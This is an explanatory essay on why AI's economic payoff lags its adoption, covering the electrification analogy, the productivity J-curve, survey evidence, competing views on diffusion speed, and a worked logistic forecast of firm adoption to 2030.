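Even when staff trust an AI system enough to rely on it, their employer may see little return for years. A hospital that buys software to draft discharge letters still has to connect it to patient records, decide who signs the letters and find other work for the typists. Such spending on reorganisation, training, data and processes is called complementary investment, and a new technology often doesn't pay off without it.

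The delay tends to be longest for general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electricity and computers, which spread across many industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Such a technology has no single use, so each firm has to work out for itself what to change. People who expect slow gains from AI often point to how long factories took to benefit from electricity.

### How factories took up electricity

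The economic historian Paul David described this delay in a 1990 article. The first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but by 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920 and more than three-quarters by 1929. Manufacturing productivity growth sped up sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

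In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shafts, so owners built factories with several storeys and heavy floors and ceilings to support the equipment. Many of the first owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before.

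The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own electric motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and switch off one machine without stopping the others. Getting these gains required a new building, a new layout and managers who knew how to run the new factory, so an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to scrap it.

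Waiting to rebuild can by itself explain a long delay. Suppose a factory lasts 40 years and owners install electric motors only when they rebuild. Then 2.5% of factories convert each year, and it takes 20 years to convert half of them, even if every owner agrees from the start that electricity is better.

### Lags for other technologies

Electricity was not unusually slow for its time. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied a lot between technologies and countries, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

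The 45-year average is a poor basis for AI forecasts. It includes nineteenth-century inventions and many poor countries, so it is too long for a recent technology in a rich country. It also measures how long a technology took to reach a country, and generative AI reached about half the population within three years of its launch.

For AI, the remaining lag is between adoption and results. Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags have shortened, but this doesn't show that results now follow adoption sooner. A firm can buy a chatbot subscription in minutes and still take years to reorganise its work around it.

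### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave the best-known account of this second lag in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argue that official statistics first understate and then overstate the effect of a general-purpose technology, because statisticians don't count most complementary investment. It happens in four steps:

1. A firm buys the new technology and pays staff to redesign processes, clean up data and train colleagues.
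2. Statisticians count those staff as an input, but they don't count the better processes as output. Measured productivity falls.
3. The new processes start to raise output. Statisticians count the extra output but not the hidden capital that helped to produce it, so measured productivity rises too much.
4. Once the firm's hidden investment grows no faster than its other investment, the two errors roughly cancel out.

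The difference between the two ways of counting is:

measured productivity = goods sold ÷ (labour + visible capital)

true productivity = (goods sold + new hidden capital) ÷ (labour + visible capital + hidden capital)

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's processes instead. From the third year, all 100 make goods and produce 112 units a year. The redesign is hidden capital that took 20 units' worth of work to build. If wear and forgone interest come to 30% of its value a year, the firm should subtract 6 units from its annual gain of 12.

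| Year | Goods sold | Measured productivity | With the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 112 | 112 | 106 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 24%, while the true gain is a single rise of 6%. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would have made American productivity 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figure.

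However, an early dip is weak evidence that a gain will follow. If the redesign in the example had failed, the first two years would have looked the same. A forecaster who calls every disappointing result the bottom of a J-curve can't be proved wrong until the gains are long overdue.

### AI in American factories

The best test of the J-curve for AI covers manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey plants and firms about their AI use in 2017 and 2021. About 23% of plants used some form of AI in 2021, for tasks such as quality control and equipment maintenance. This was before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly software that makes predictions from data or recognises images.

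McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into an index of how much AI it used. They estimated the early loss in three ways, and the estimates differ greatly.

| Method | Effect of one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Comparing similar plants in 2021 | Productivity about 1.3% lower |
| Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Value added about 2% lower |
| Using managers' answers about AI skills | Productivity about 44% lower |

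The first two methods could understate the loss if well-run businesses are more likely to adopt AI. The third tries to avoid that problem by comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. Plants without this barrier used slightly more AI, and McElheran and colleagues assume the barrier affected productivity only through AI use.

The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Plants without the barrier were about 6% less productive per worker, but their AI index was only a twelfth of a standard deviation higher. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use, which in effect multiplies the gap by 12. If part of the gap had another cause, such as if managers who overrate their own skills also run worse plants, the method would multiply that part by 12 as well.

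McElheran and colleagues tested this assumption in workshops that make one-off products and in firms with a single plant, where managers' answers about skills had no link to AI use. Those answers had no significant link to productivity there either, which supports the assumption. Even so, the 44% loss applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision to adopt depended on having the skills. These plants had less digital information than most and were seldom at their firm's headquarters, so they were badly prepared for AI. The typical loss was probably closer to 2%.

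Older firms lost the most. In the comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017, the estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years gained from AI straight away, while a 25-year-old firm lost about 2% and a 50-year-old firm about 4%. Firms trying to enter new markets lost less than others.

At plants at least 25 years old, AI seems to have displaced management routines that had worked well. Front-line workers reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that the lost routines account for roughly half of the productivity loss at these plants. The owner of an old steam-powered factory likewise had more to lose by rebuilding than someone building on an empty site.

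The study also tested whether the dip was real or only a result of how statisticians count. Profits fell, but they would have fallen in either case because redesigning work costs money. Stocks of half-finished goods are better evidence, and they rose at plants that adopted AI, as they would if production no longer flowed smoothly. Those plants also bought more robots and shed workers. The early loss therefore came at least partly from a real disruption.

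Among firms that survived from 2017 to 2021, one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with about 0.8% more growth in employment over the next four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in output per worker. Employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5% over the same period. The productivity advantage was about 2% for new firms and disappeared for firms about 46 years old.

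These gains are small next to the losses. At 0.3% every four years, a firm would need more than 20 years to make up a 2% loss. Recovery would be faster if gains speed up, as the J-curve implies, but the study has not yet observed adopters coming out ahead. It also leaves out firms that closed before 2021, which McElheran and colleagues acknowledge probably overstates the later gains.

Large companies had another advantage, because plants that did not use AI were about 40% more productive if other plants in the same firm did. That estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss, so its size is equally doubtful. But if the effect is positive, a study of single plants would miss part of the return.

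### More use, but no more profit

The most recent figures on company profits look like the early part of a J-curve. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey from May and June 2026. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

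But the share of respondents who credited AI with any gain in operating profit stayed at about 37%. The share of "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant, stayed at about 6%. Even so, 80% of respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive.

Some of that personal gain may be imaginary, since people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. Some may be real but not show up in the accounts. If an analyst finishes a report two hours sooner but the committee that approves it still meets once a month, the firm earns nothing extra.

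McKinsey, which sells advice on this kind of redesign, reported that nearly three-quarters of high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. There were 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so about 16% of the respondents who had redesigned workflows were high performers, compared with about 2% of those who had not. Redesign may be close to necessary for a large gain, but most organisations that tried it had not got one yet.

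The survey's respondents also overestimated job cuts. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The result was much the same for the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded doesn't explain it. For the coming year, 39% expect a reduction. If the ratio of reported to expected reductions stayed the same, about 17% would report one.

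The J-curve predicts flat profits alongside wider use, but the same pattern would appear if AI agents were not yet good enough to do much of the work. The difference matters to forecasters because better models could quickly fix a lack of capability but might do little to speed up reorganisation.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, attribute the delay to slow reorganisation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's economic effects to unfold over decades and compares them with the electrification of factories. He and Kapoor expect the effects to be profound, but they call AI "normal" because they expect those effects to come through the same steps as with earlier general-purpose technologies.

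They divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, early users learn what to do with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In software, for example, the language model came first, then the AI code editor, then individuals who used the editor to make simple apps. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model directly speeds up only the first.

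In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the last stage is so slow. Users change their habits gradually, but organisations may not change at all unless many people agree to it. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. AI also tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottleneck is a rule or an approval. In law, competition can cancel out the gain, since a case may take just as long if both sides use AI to write longer filings.

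Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the evidence for rapid adoption measures access rather than use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently needed roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day.

They also offer an explanation for why AI seems to be spreading faster than it is. Someone who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to save up for a computer and a connection, and learned about the web at work or from friends in the meantime. AI companies can give everyone access to a new capability on the day they release it. People have to decide repeatedly whether to use it, which makes the change feel sudden even when most decide not to use it.

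### The case that AI installs itself

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts very rapid AI progress. It argues that they look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts choosing prediction software, when the most aggressive users set the pace.

The group argues that AI is now so general, and used so much like a human assistant, that fitting it into existing work takes almost no effort. A hospital that wanted a tool for predicting sepsis had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot types in a question. In surveys the group cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

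Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence very differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Both figures could be accurate if the surveys reached different doctors or defined use differently, and neither measures how often a chatbot changes a treatment.

The two sides also disagree about whether hours of use matter. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that Americans spent only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2024. The AI Futures Project replied that a single short session can affect an important decision, and that hours would rise quickly in any case. Hours did rise quickly, reaching 6.3% by May 2026, nearly double the top of the earlier range.

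The group's larger argument is about AI developers, who face few rules, know their own tools well and can use each model to help build the next. The group expects this to produce a self-reinforcing loop between 2027 and 2035, ending in systems capable enough to help remove other obstacles, including bureaucratic ones. It concedes that factories are harder, because someone has to build robots and refit the plant, but doesn't think this will stop AI for long.

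### The case that AI can't do the job yet

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) also rejects the comparison with electricity, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs need. Above all, he thinks they can't learn on the job as a person does.

Patel compares AI with a new employee. Firms hire people all the time, although it is hard to tell a good candidate from a bad one and a new recruit takes months to become useful. An AI system with human abilities could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and once one copy had worked well, the company could run as many more as it liked. It should therefore be easier to take on than a person. Patel concludes that if firms still prefer to hire people, the AI must be worse at the work.

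The comparison between AI and a new recruit is strong for jobs that already exist. Firms have payrolls, managers and training schemes designed for recruits, and an AI system that could use them would need little complementary investment. But a recruit who fits into an existing job leaves the firm much as it was. An AI system that did the same would be like the large electric motor that replaced a factory's steam engine but drove the same old shafts. The firm would save on wages, possibly an enormous amount, but would still have to reorganize to get the remaining gains.

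Unlike an AI system, a recruit can also be liable for mistakes. In jobs such as architecture, a firm could therefore have a good reason to hire a person even if the AI did better work.

Patel's main evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he wrote that the AI labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude (about 10,000 times) smaller. The gap was closer to 1,000 times. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together taking in about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025, and 10,000 times that is $300 trillion, far more than the world's annual economic output.

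Revenue is also an unreliable measure of capability, because competition between labs pushes prices down. If AI did all the work of an employee who earns $60,000 a year and the lab charged $1,000 for it, labs could take over $40 trillion of work at that rate and earn less than $700 billion. The hours of work firms hand over to AI would be a better measure.

The AI Futures Project and Patel therefore disagree with each other as well as with Narayanan and Kapoor. The group thinks AI is already spreading very fast. Patel thinks it isn't doing much yet because it isn't capable enough, and he expects human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. A chart by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, groups people in the wider debate by when they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably. It puts Narayanan and Kapoor among those who expect this to take more than ten years, partly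 because of friction inside organisations and partly because today's AI is still limited in capability and brittle.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

AI has spread furthest in software, but both explanations predict that. Code is easy to test, and few regulators are involved. As Patel points out, a program's source code also contains much of what a new employee would have to learn, so a model can pick it up by reading. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of McKinsey's respondents were in organisations scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The manufacturing figure is just as ambiguous, because many of the respondents work for banks or consultancies that have no factories, which makes manufacturing look further behind than it is.

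It is more useful to compare users who have the same AI but face different obstacles. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one such comparison in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A programmer at a large company can install Claude Code as easily as one at a start-up, yet Amodei said that large companies adopt it many months later. They need approval from lawyers, security staff and compliance staff, and senior managers have to justify the cost to the people below them.

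This delay is real, and it doesn't depend on what the model can do. It lasts months rather than decades, but Amodei, who sells the tool, was describing only the time it takes to start using it. His account doesn't cover how long a company then takes to reorganise around it.

McKinsey's figures for large and small organisations are some evidence that the need for complementary investment slows the use of AI agents. Agents improved a great deal between the summers of 2025 and 2026, and both groups could buy the same ones, but only large organisations advanced in their use. If capability were the only constraint, both groups should have advanced. If agents could install themselves, small organisations should have gained the most, because they have fewer technical staff. Small organisations may have less work that suits an agent, but they also have less money and fewer people to redesign how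 they work.

Patel's experience in his own business suggests that slow institutions aren't the only cause of delay. He has tried for years to build AI tools for tasks such as choosing the best clips from an interview transcript. He has no legal department to persuade, and the task involves only text. Yet he rates the results at perhaps seven out of ten and still hires people, because he can't teach the model his preferences over time as he can teach an editor. One user's experience can't show how common this problem is.

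Some obstacles to adoption can disappear quickly, as ChatGPT's "thinking" models show. For almost a year, users could choose a more capable model and hardly any did, so capability was not what held them back. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to the thinking model automatically when a question seemed to need it, and use rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people were slow to change their habits, but OpenAI removed the delay by changing the product. A product change can get users past a menu they never open, but OpenAI can't remove a hospital's approval process that way.

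Large software rewrites in 2026 are the best evidence that AI can do some of the complementary investment itself. Old programs are a common obstacle to reorganisation because much of the firm depends on them and replacing them takes years. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a team one or two years.

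These rewrites also count against part of Patel's argument, because agents that can replace a program of half a million lines in 11 days can do far more than those he described in December 2025. But a rewrite suits an agent unusually well. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, tests can check whether it does, and the program's users don't have to change anything.

How much this shortens the delay depends on how much of the delay is software. Suppose a firm needs 24 months to reorganise its customer service around AI. Eight of those go on connecting and replacing software, and 16 on training staff, agreeing new job descriptions and satisfying regulators. If agents do the software work five times faster, then

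new delay = 16 + 8 ÷ 5 = 17.6 months

which is 27% shorter. Even if the software work took no time at all, the delay would fall by only a third. Amodei made the same general point in the interview, that speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts to set the pace.

AI seems to make the software part easier for firms. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with AI coding tools. An AI system might also shorten the remaining 16 months by drafting the training material or the paperwork for the regulator, but staff still have to learn the new way of working and the regulator still has to read the application.

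New firms could avoid most of the 16 months, since they have no old routines to replace. McElheran and colleagues' finding that young firms gained from AI at once supports this, as does the role of new factories in electrification. AI may shorten the delay most by letting new firms grow at the expense of old ones, in which case surveys of existing firms would be slow to show the effect.

Amodei, whose position is between the two sides, thinks the technology and its spread are both growing exponentially, with the spread somewhat behind. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. But revenue can grow much faster than adoption, so it is weak evidence of how quickly most firms are adopting AI.

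Amodei's spending plans are more informative than the growth rate. He thinks AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive within one to three years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. He therefore won't order computing power as if revenue will keep growing tenfold, because being wrong by a year could bankrupt Anthropic. Although he is confident about the technology and has billions at stake, he still treats the speed of diffusion as the main uncertainty.

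On the evidence so far, the limits of AI's capabilities explained much of the slow uptake until 2025 but explain less of it now. Access and software no longer cause long delays, but reorganisation still does, at least in older and regulated organisations. Nobody has shown that reorganisation will take decades this time. Electrification took about 40 years partly because buildings last that long, and job descriptions and software are much easier to replace.

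### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that a new model, whether disappointing or impressive, should not affect anyone's view of their argument, because the argument concerns what happens after a model's release. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without human help. Even if it doesn't, they should change their minds if slow organisations start to adopt AI quickly. It would be strong evidence against them if hospitals, insurers and government offices handed whole processes to AI within two or three years of being able to. A jump in McKinsey's 37% would also be strong evidence against them if the share of organisations that have redesigned their work did not rise, because that would mean AI can pay off without a redesign.

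To change its mind, the AI Futures Project would have to see capable AI fail to spread where nothing obvious stands in its way. AI developers are the clearest case, since the group's forecast depends on them. If models could do most of a researcher's tasks and the labs' progress still didn't speed up, that would suggest even the best-placed organisations have bottlenecks AI can't remove. The group should also reconsider if 2035 passes without the AI self-improvement it expects.

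Patel has come closest to stating a test of his own view. He expects the labs to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. He would have to accept that diffusion is slow if an AI system learned a job over six months as well as a person does, at a lower price, and most firms kept hiring people for jobs that don't require a human to be liable. His view would gain support if both small and large firms sharply increased their use of AI within about a year of the first model that learns this way.

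## Building a corrected forecast of AI adoption

Researchers have published several diffusion models of AI. None had more than a few years of adoption data, so each also relied on other inputs, such as the history of older technologies or assumptions about how firms influence one another.

### Diffusion models already applied to AI

*The Heterogeneous Diffusion of AI* (Wang, Yi and Harting, 2026) fits the Bass equation to surveys of people and organisations in 45 countries between 2020 and 2025. It extends the equation so that several types of organisation adopt at different speeds, people's use of AI encourages organisations to adopt it and vice versa, and barriers to adoption shrink over time. With its main settings, the model forecasts organisational adoption of 50% by 2029 and 74% by 2033.

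The strongest accelerator they found is spillover from people to organisations, as when staff who use a chatbot at home bring it to work. A simple model sets an organisation's yearly chance of adopting at p + qF + sG, where G is the share of people who use AI and s is the strength of the spillover. If s is 0.1 and half of people use AI, the spillover adds five percentage points to the chance. The evidence for this spillover comes from comparing countries, though, and a country with good internet access and educated workers is likely to have high use among both people and organisations, even if neither influences the other.

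Wang and colleagues could not detect imitation within either group, and so could not measure Bass's q, because their panel covered only two years. Their forecast for 2033 therefore depends mostly on the settings they chose. Their two headline figures, 50% in 2029 and 74% in 2033, fit both a logistic curve rising slowly toward a ceiling of 100% and one rising quickly toward a ceiling of 80%.

Their model is more useful for estimating differences between firms. In it, the fastest type of organisation reaches 50% adoption 5.2 years before the slowest, which is close to the six-year gap they observe between large and small firms. A single adoption date for all firms may be years out for both large and small ones.

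The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, based the timing of its AI forecast on how the personal computer, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing spread. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* reports that between 40% and 50% of workers were using each technology by the end of its first decade, and that adoption then slowed sharply. The paper applies a similar timeline to generative AI and projects that it will raise American productivity by 1.5% by 2035.

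The past technologies look more alike than they were because Arnon had to measure them differently. He counts workers who use a computer, everyone employed at a firm that uses cloud computing, and, for smartphones, industries in which at least 2% of job advertisements mention them. AI adoption has also moved faster than the timeline by the first measure. The RPS put AI use at work at 45.2% in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. By the second measure, the SBU already had 54% of the workforce at firms using large language models in November 2025.

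That does not refute his productivity forecast, because the adoption rate in his equation is the share of suitable tasks that people do with AI. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts fully in the RPS but barely raises that share.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026) ask in *Toward a new AI winter* whether adoption could collapse, which neither the Bass model nor a logistic curve allows. In their model, investment raises supply, supply uses up demand, and investment then falls until demand recovers. They link each of ten technologies to five others, so that growth in one raises the ceiling for its neighbours. If investment and the links are both weak, the system settles down. If either is strong, it goes through irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually falls to zero.

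Roman and Bertolotti chose this model's parameters to illustrate typical behaviour rather than fitting it to AI adoption. They compared the results by eye with 6.1 million trades in non-fungible tokens (digital collectibles), records of computer chip performance and data on language model progress. The assumption that supply uses up demand suits food, their own example, better than software that a firm uses every day. Their work gives forecasters a reason to assign some probability to a fall in AI use, but no way to estimate that probability.

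Some forecasters use several scenarios instead of a single curve. The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* has three, each covering ten years. The estimated gain in labour productivity growth ranges from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. Scenarios show the uncertainty, but nobody can score their accuracy unless they come with probabilities.

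### Checking the starting figures

The BTOS can support a simple worked forecast. Under its original question, the share of firms using AI in production rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9.6% in September 2025.

The second figure needs care because it is derived from Allen's statement that adoption rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, over the year, and because his series averages four surveys at a time, as the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) explains. Single surveys gave slightly different readings. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites 9.7% for early August, and Goldschlag gives 10% for September. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) also gives 10%, for October, after gains of 2.3 points in the first year and 4.0 in the second.

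Constant growth magnifies even a 0.4-point difference. A forecaster who starts from 9.6% and extends the growth rate to September 2030 gets 104% of firms, while one who starts from 10% gets 120%.

Two endpoints also don't show whether the trend changed between them. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fits two straight lines to the same series and finds that the trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around late August 2024. He estimated the date of the change from the data, which tends to make a break look sharper than it was, and he describes the result as exploratory. But firms' own expectations began to climb in the same month, which makes a real change more likely.

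### Extending the series to 2030

For a logistic curve with a ceiling of m, the ratio of adopters to eventual adopters who have yet to adopt, N / (m − N), grows by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 50% of firms, the calculation runs as follows:

1. In September 2023 the ratio was 3.7 / 46.3, or 0.080.
2. In September 2025 it was 9.6 / 40.4, or 0.238. It had grown 2.97 times in two years, or 1.72 times a year.
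3. Five more years at 1.72 times a year bring it to 3.62.
4. Adoption in September 2030 is then 50% × 3.62 / 4.62, or about 39%.

The table repeats this with a ceiling of 90% and adds two forecasts with no ceiling.

| Method | September 2026 | September 2028 | September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth (61% a year) | 15.5% | 40% | 104% |
| Logistic curve, 90% ceiling | 15.0% | 32% | 55% |
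| Logistic curve, 50% ceiling | 14.5% | 27% | 39% |
| Straight line (4.4 points a year) | 14.0% | 23% | 32% |

The two logistic curves differ by half a percentage point in 2026 and by 15 points in 2030. The 2026 gap is smaller than the amount the BTOS can vary by chance. In early 2026, the national rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two consecutive surveys, then rose again.

The 2026 column can't be checked directly, because the Bureau had replaced the question by September 2026 and the rate under the new wording has to be converted. Kent Applied's table of the surveys gives 17.3% for the first round under the new wording and 24.6% for the round ending on 4 October 2026. The last rate under the old question was 10%, so an analyst could divide 24.6% by 1.73 and get 14.2%, close to the logistic forecasts. Or the analyst could assume that a fixed 7.3% of firms used AI only outside production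 and subtract them from 24.6%, which gives 17.3%, higher than any forecast for 2026. The published series doesn't show which conversion is right.

### A range for the ceiling

The first correction is to the ceiling, because the growth rate that fits the data depends on it. The lower the ceiling, the higher the growth rate needed to reach 9.6% by 2025.

Early adoption data barely constrain the ceiling on adoption, so forecasters have to estimate its range from other evidence, usually starting with the work that AI could do. Arnon uses ratings of how much of each task a language model could perform, and estimates that 40% of American labour income goes to work that AI could do. The share of such tasks ranges from 2.6% in building maintenance to 75.5% in office support. He then assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that work, which amounts to just under 10% of the economy.

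Both steps are open to dispute. Acemoglu used the same ratings and found that 20% of the economy was exposed, half of Arnon's figure. Most of the gap comes from tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of, which Arnon counts at 70% and Acemoglu leaves out. The 23% comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues, which Yu and colleagues describe as a study of computer vision. The research found most uses unattractive if a firm had to build the model itself. A firm can rent a chatbot for a few dollars a month, so 23% may be much too low for generative AI.

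Even a perfect estimate of the share of work exposed to AI would not give a ceiling for the BTOS, because the BTOS counts firms. If every firm used AI for a tenth of its work, 10% of work would involve AI but 100% of firms would be adopters. To convert a share of work into a share of firms, suppose that each kind of task a firm does has a 9.2% chance (40% × 23%) of being worth giving to AI, independently of the others. The chance that a firm has at least one use for AI is then 38% with 5 kinds of task, 62% with 10, and 85% with 20. The independence assumption is crude, since a firm with one suitable task probably has others, but the calculation helps to explain why large firms adopt more. It also suggests that a ceiling well above 10% is consistent with Arnon's modest estimate of AI's effect on the economy.

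Adoption among today's leading firms and sectors also helps in choosing a ceiling. In August 2025 about one in four firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI to produce goods or services. A ceiling of 30% for the whole economy would mean that the average industry never gets far beyond the information sector's August 2025 rate. Under the broader wording, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds rates of 50% to 60% among large firms and in knowledge-intensive sectors. A 90% ceiling would require nearly every small builder and restaurant to use AI in its main work, but the most common reason firms gave for having no plans to use AI was that it didn't apply to their business.

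A ceiling between 30% and 90%, with 50% in the middle, therefore seems reasonable for the old question. With a ceiling of 30%, the logistic curve reaches 27% in 2030. So the first correction lowers the forecast from 104% to between 27% and 55%.

### Timing from past technologies

The second correction concerns speed. Goldschlag lists how long some earlier technologies took to spread in the United States, and we can calculate how long the logistic curve with a 90% ceiling takes to show the same increases in adoption.

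| Technology | Rise | Time taken | Time on the AI curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, share of factory power | 9% to 53% | 20 years (1909–1929) | 5 years |
| Computers, share of employed adults using one at work | 24.6% to 49.8% | 13 years (1984–1997) | 2.3 years |
| Social media, share of adults | 5% to over 40% | 5 years (2005–2010) | 5 years |

The uncorrected curve therefore implies that firms will adopt AI about as fast as people adopted social media, and four to six times as fast as workplaces adopted electricity and computers. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to slow the curve. But AI doesn't require new factories or desks, and workers have adopted it much faster than they adopted computers, so slowing the curve to the pace of computer adoption in the 1980s would go too far.

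A middle course is to halve the growth rate. If a forecaster halves it from September 2025, both logistic curves give about 12% for September 2026. Even the lower of the two conversions of the actual adoption rate, 14.2%, is well above that, so the growth rate can't have halved then. A forecaster can still halve it from September 2026. Four years at half the growth rate produce the same rise as two years at the full rate, so the corrected forecast for 2030 equals the uncorrected one for 2028, which is 22% with a ceiling of 30%, 27% with a ceiling of 50% and 32% with a ceiling of 90%.

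Combining each ceiling with each speed gives six forecasts for 2030: 22%, 27%, 27%, 32%, 39% and 55%. With equal weights, their median is about 30%. Equal weights are a judgement, and recent data are evidence against the slower curves. Under the new wording, the national rate rose by 2.2 points in the 24 weeks to early May 2026 and by 5.5 points in the 26 weeks after that. If the three slower curves together get a quarter of the weight instead of half, the median lies between 32% and 39%.

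The straight-line forecast, the simplest method, uses no ceiling and no data from past technologies, and it gives 32%. After two corrections, the elaborate method gives a similar figure, but it also gives a range and a reason for each end of it.

### Separate curves for assisted and delegated work

The BTOS counts a firm where staff ask a chatbot for advice the same as one where AI agents settle insurance claims. Delegating work to agents started later, depends more on trust and needs more reorganisation than asking for advice, so it should have its own adoption curve.

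*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues for stacking curves in this way because each new kind of AI can raise the ceiling. The index scores a firm's progress on a ten-point scale by adding three logistic curves, one for each successive wave of AI. The first wave covers predictive models and automated reporting, and the last covers systems of cooperating agents. The index's values are calibrated assumptions, however, and stacking works there only because the curves add up to a score. In a forecast of the share of firms using AI, adding a delegation curve to the adoption curve would count some firms twice, since nearly every firm that delegates work to AI already uses it in other ways. Such a forecast should treat delegating firms as a subset of adopters.

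There is little data for drawing an adoption curve for delegation to AI. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of the Census Bureau's research, reports that about two-thirds of the firms using AI used it mainly to help workers with their tasks, while 2% had cut jobs because of it. Since 18% of firms used AI, delegation could have been the main use at no more than about 6% of all firms.

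Yu and colleagues measured something closer to delegation in large companies. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each S&P 500 company from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business), based on the passages about AI in its annual report to US regulators. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Technology companies made up two-thirds of those scoring 5, which implies that only about 4% of other companies did. Companies face legal penalties for misleading statements in these reports, so the reports should contain less hype than press releases. But a company can embed AI deeply and still have people approve every decision.

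If 2% of all firms had delegated substantial work to AI by September 2026 and the ceiling is 30%, the forecast for 2030 depends on the growth rate. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) assumes a logistic growth rate of 0.85 a year for AI agents and compares it with fitted rates of 0.25 for nine years of McKinsey's adoption surveys and 0.13 for the share of job advertisements that mention AI.

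| Growth rate taken from | Rate per year | Firms delegating in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements mentioning AI | 0.13 | 3% |
| McKinsey's surveys of AI use | 0.25 | 5% |
| Assumption for AI agents | 0.85 | 20% |

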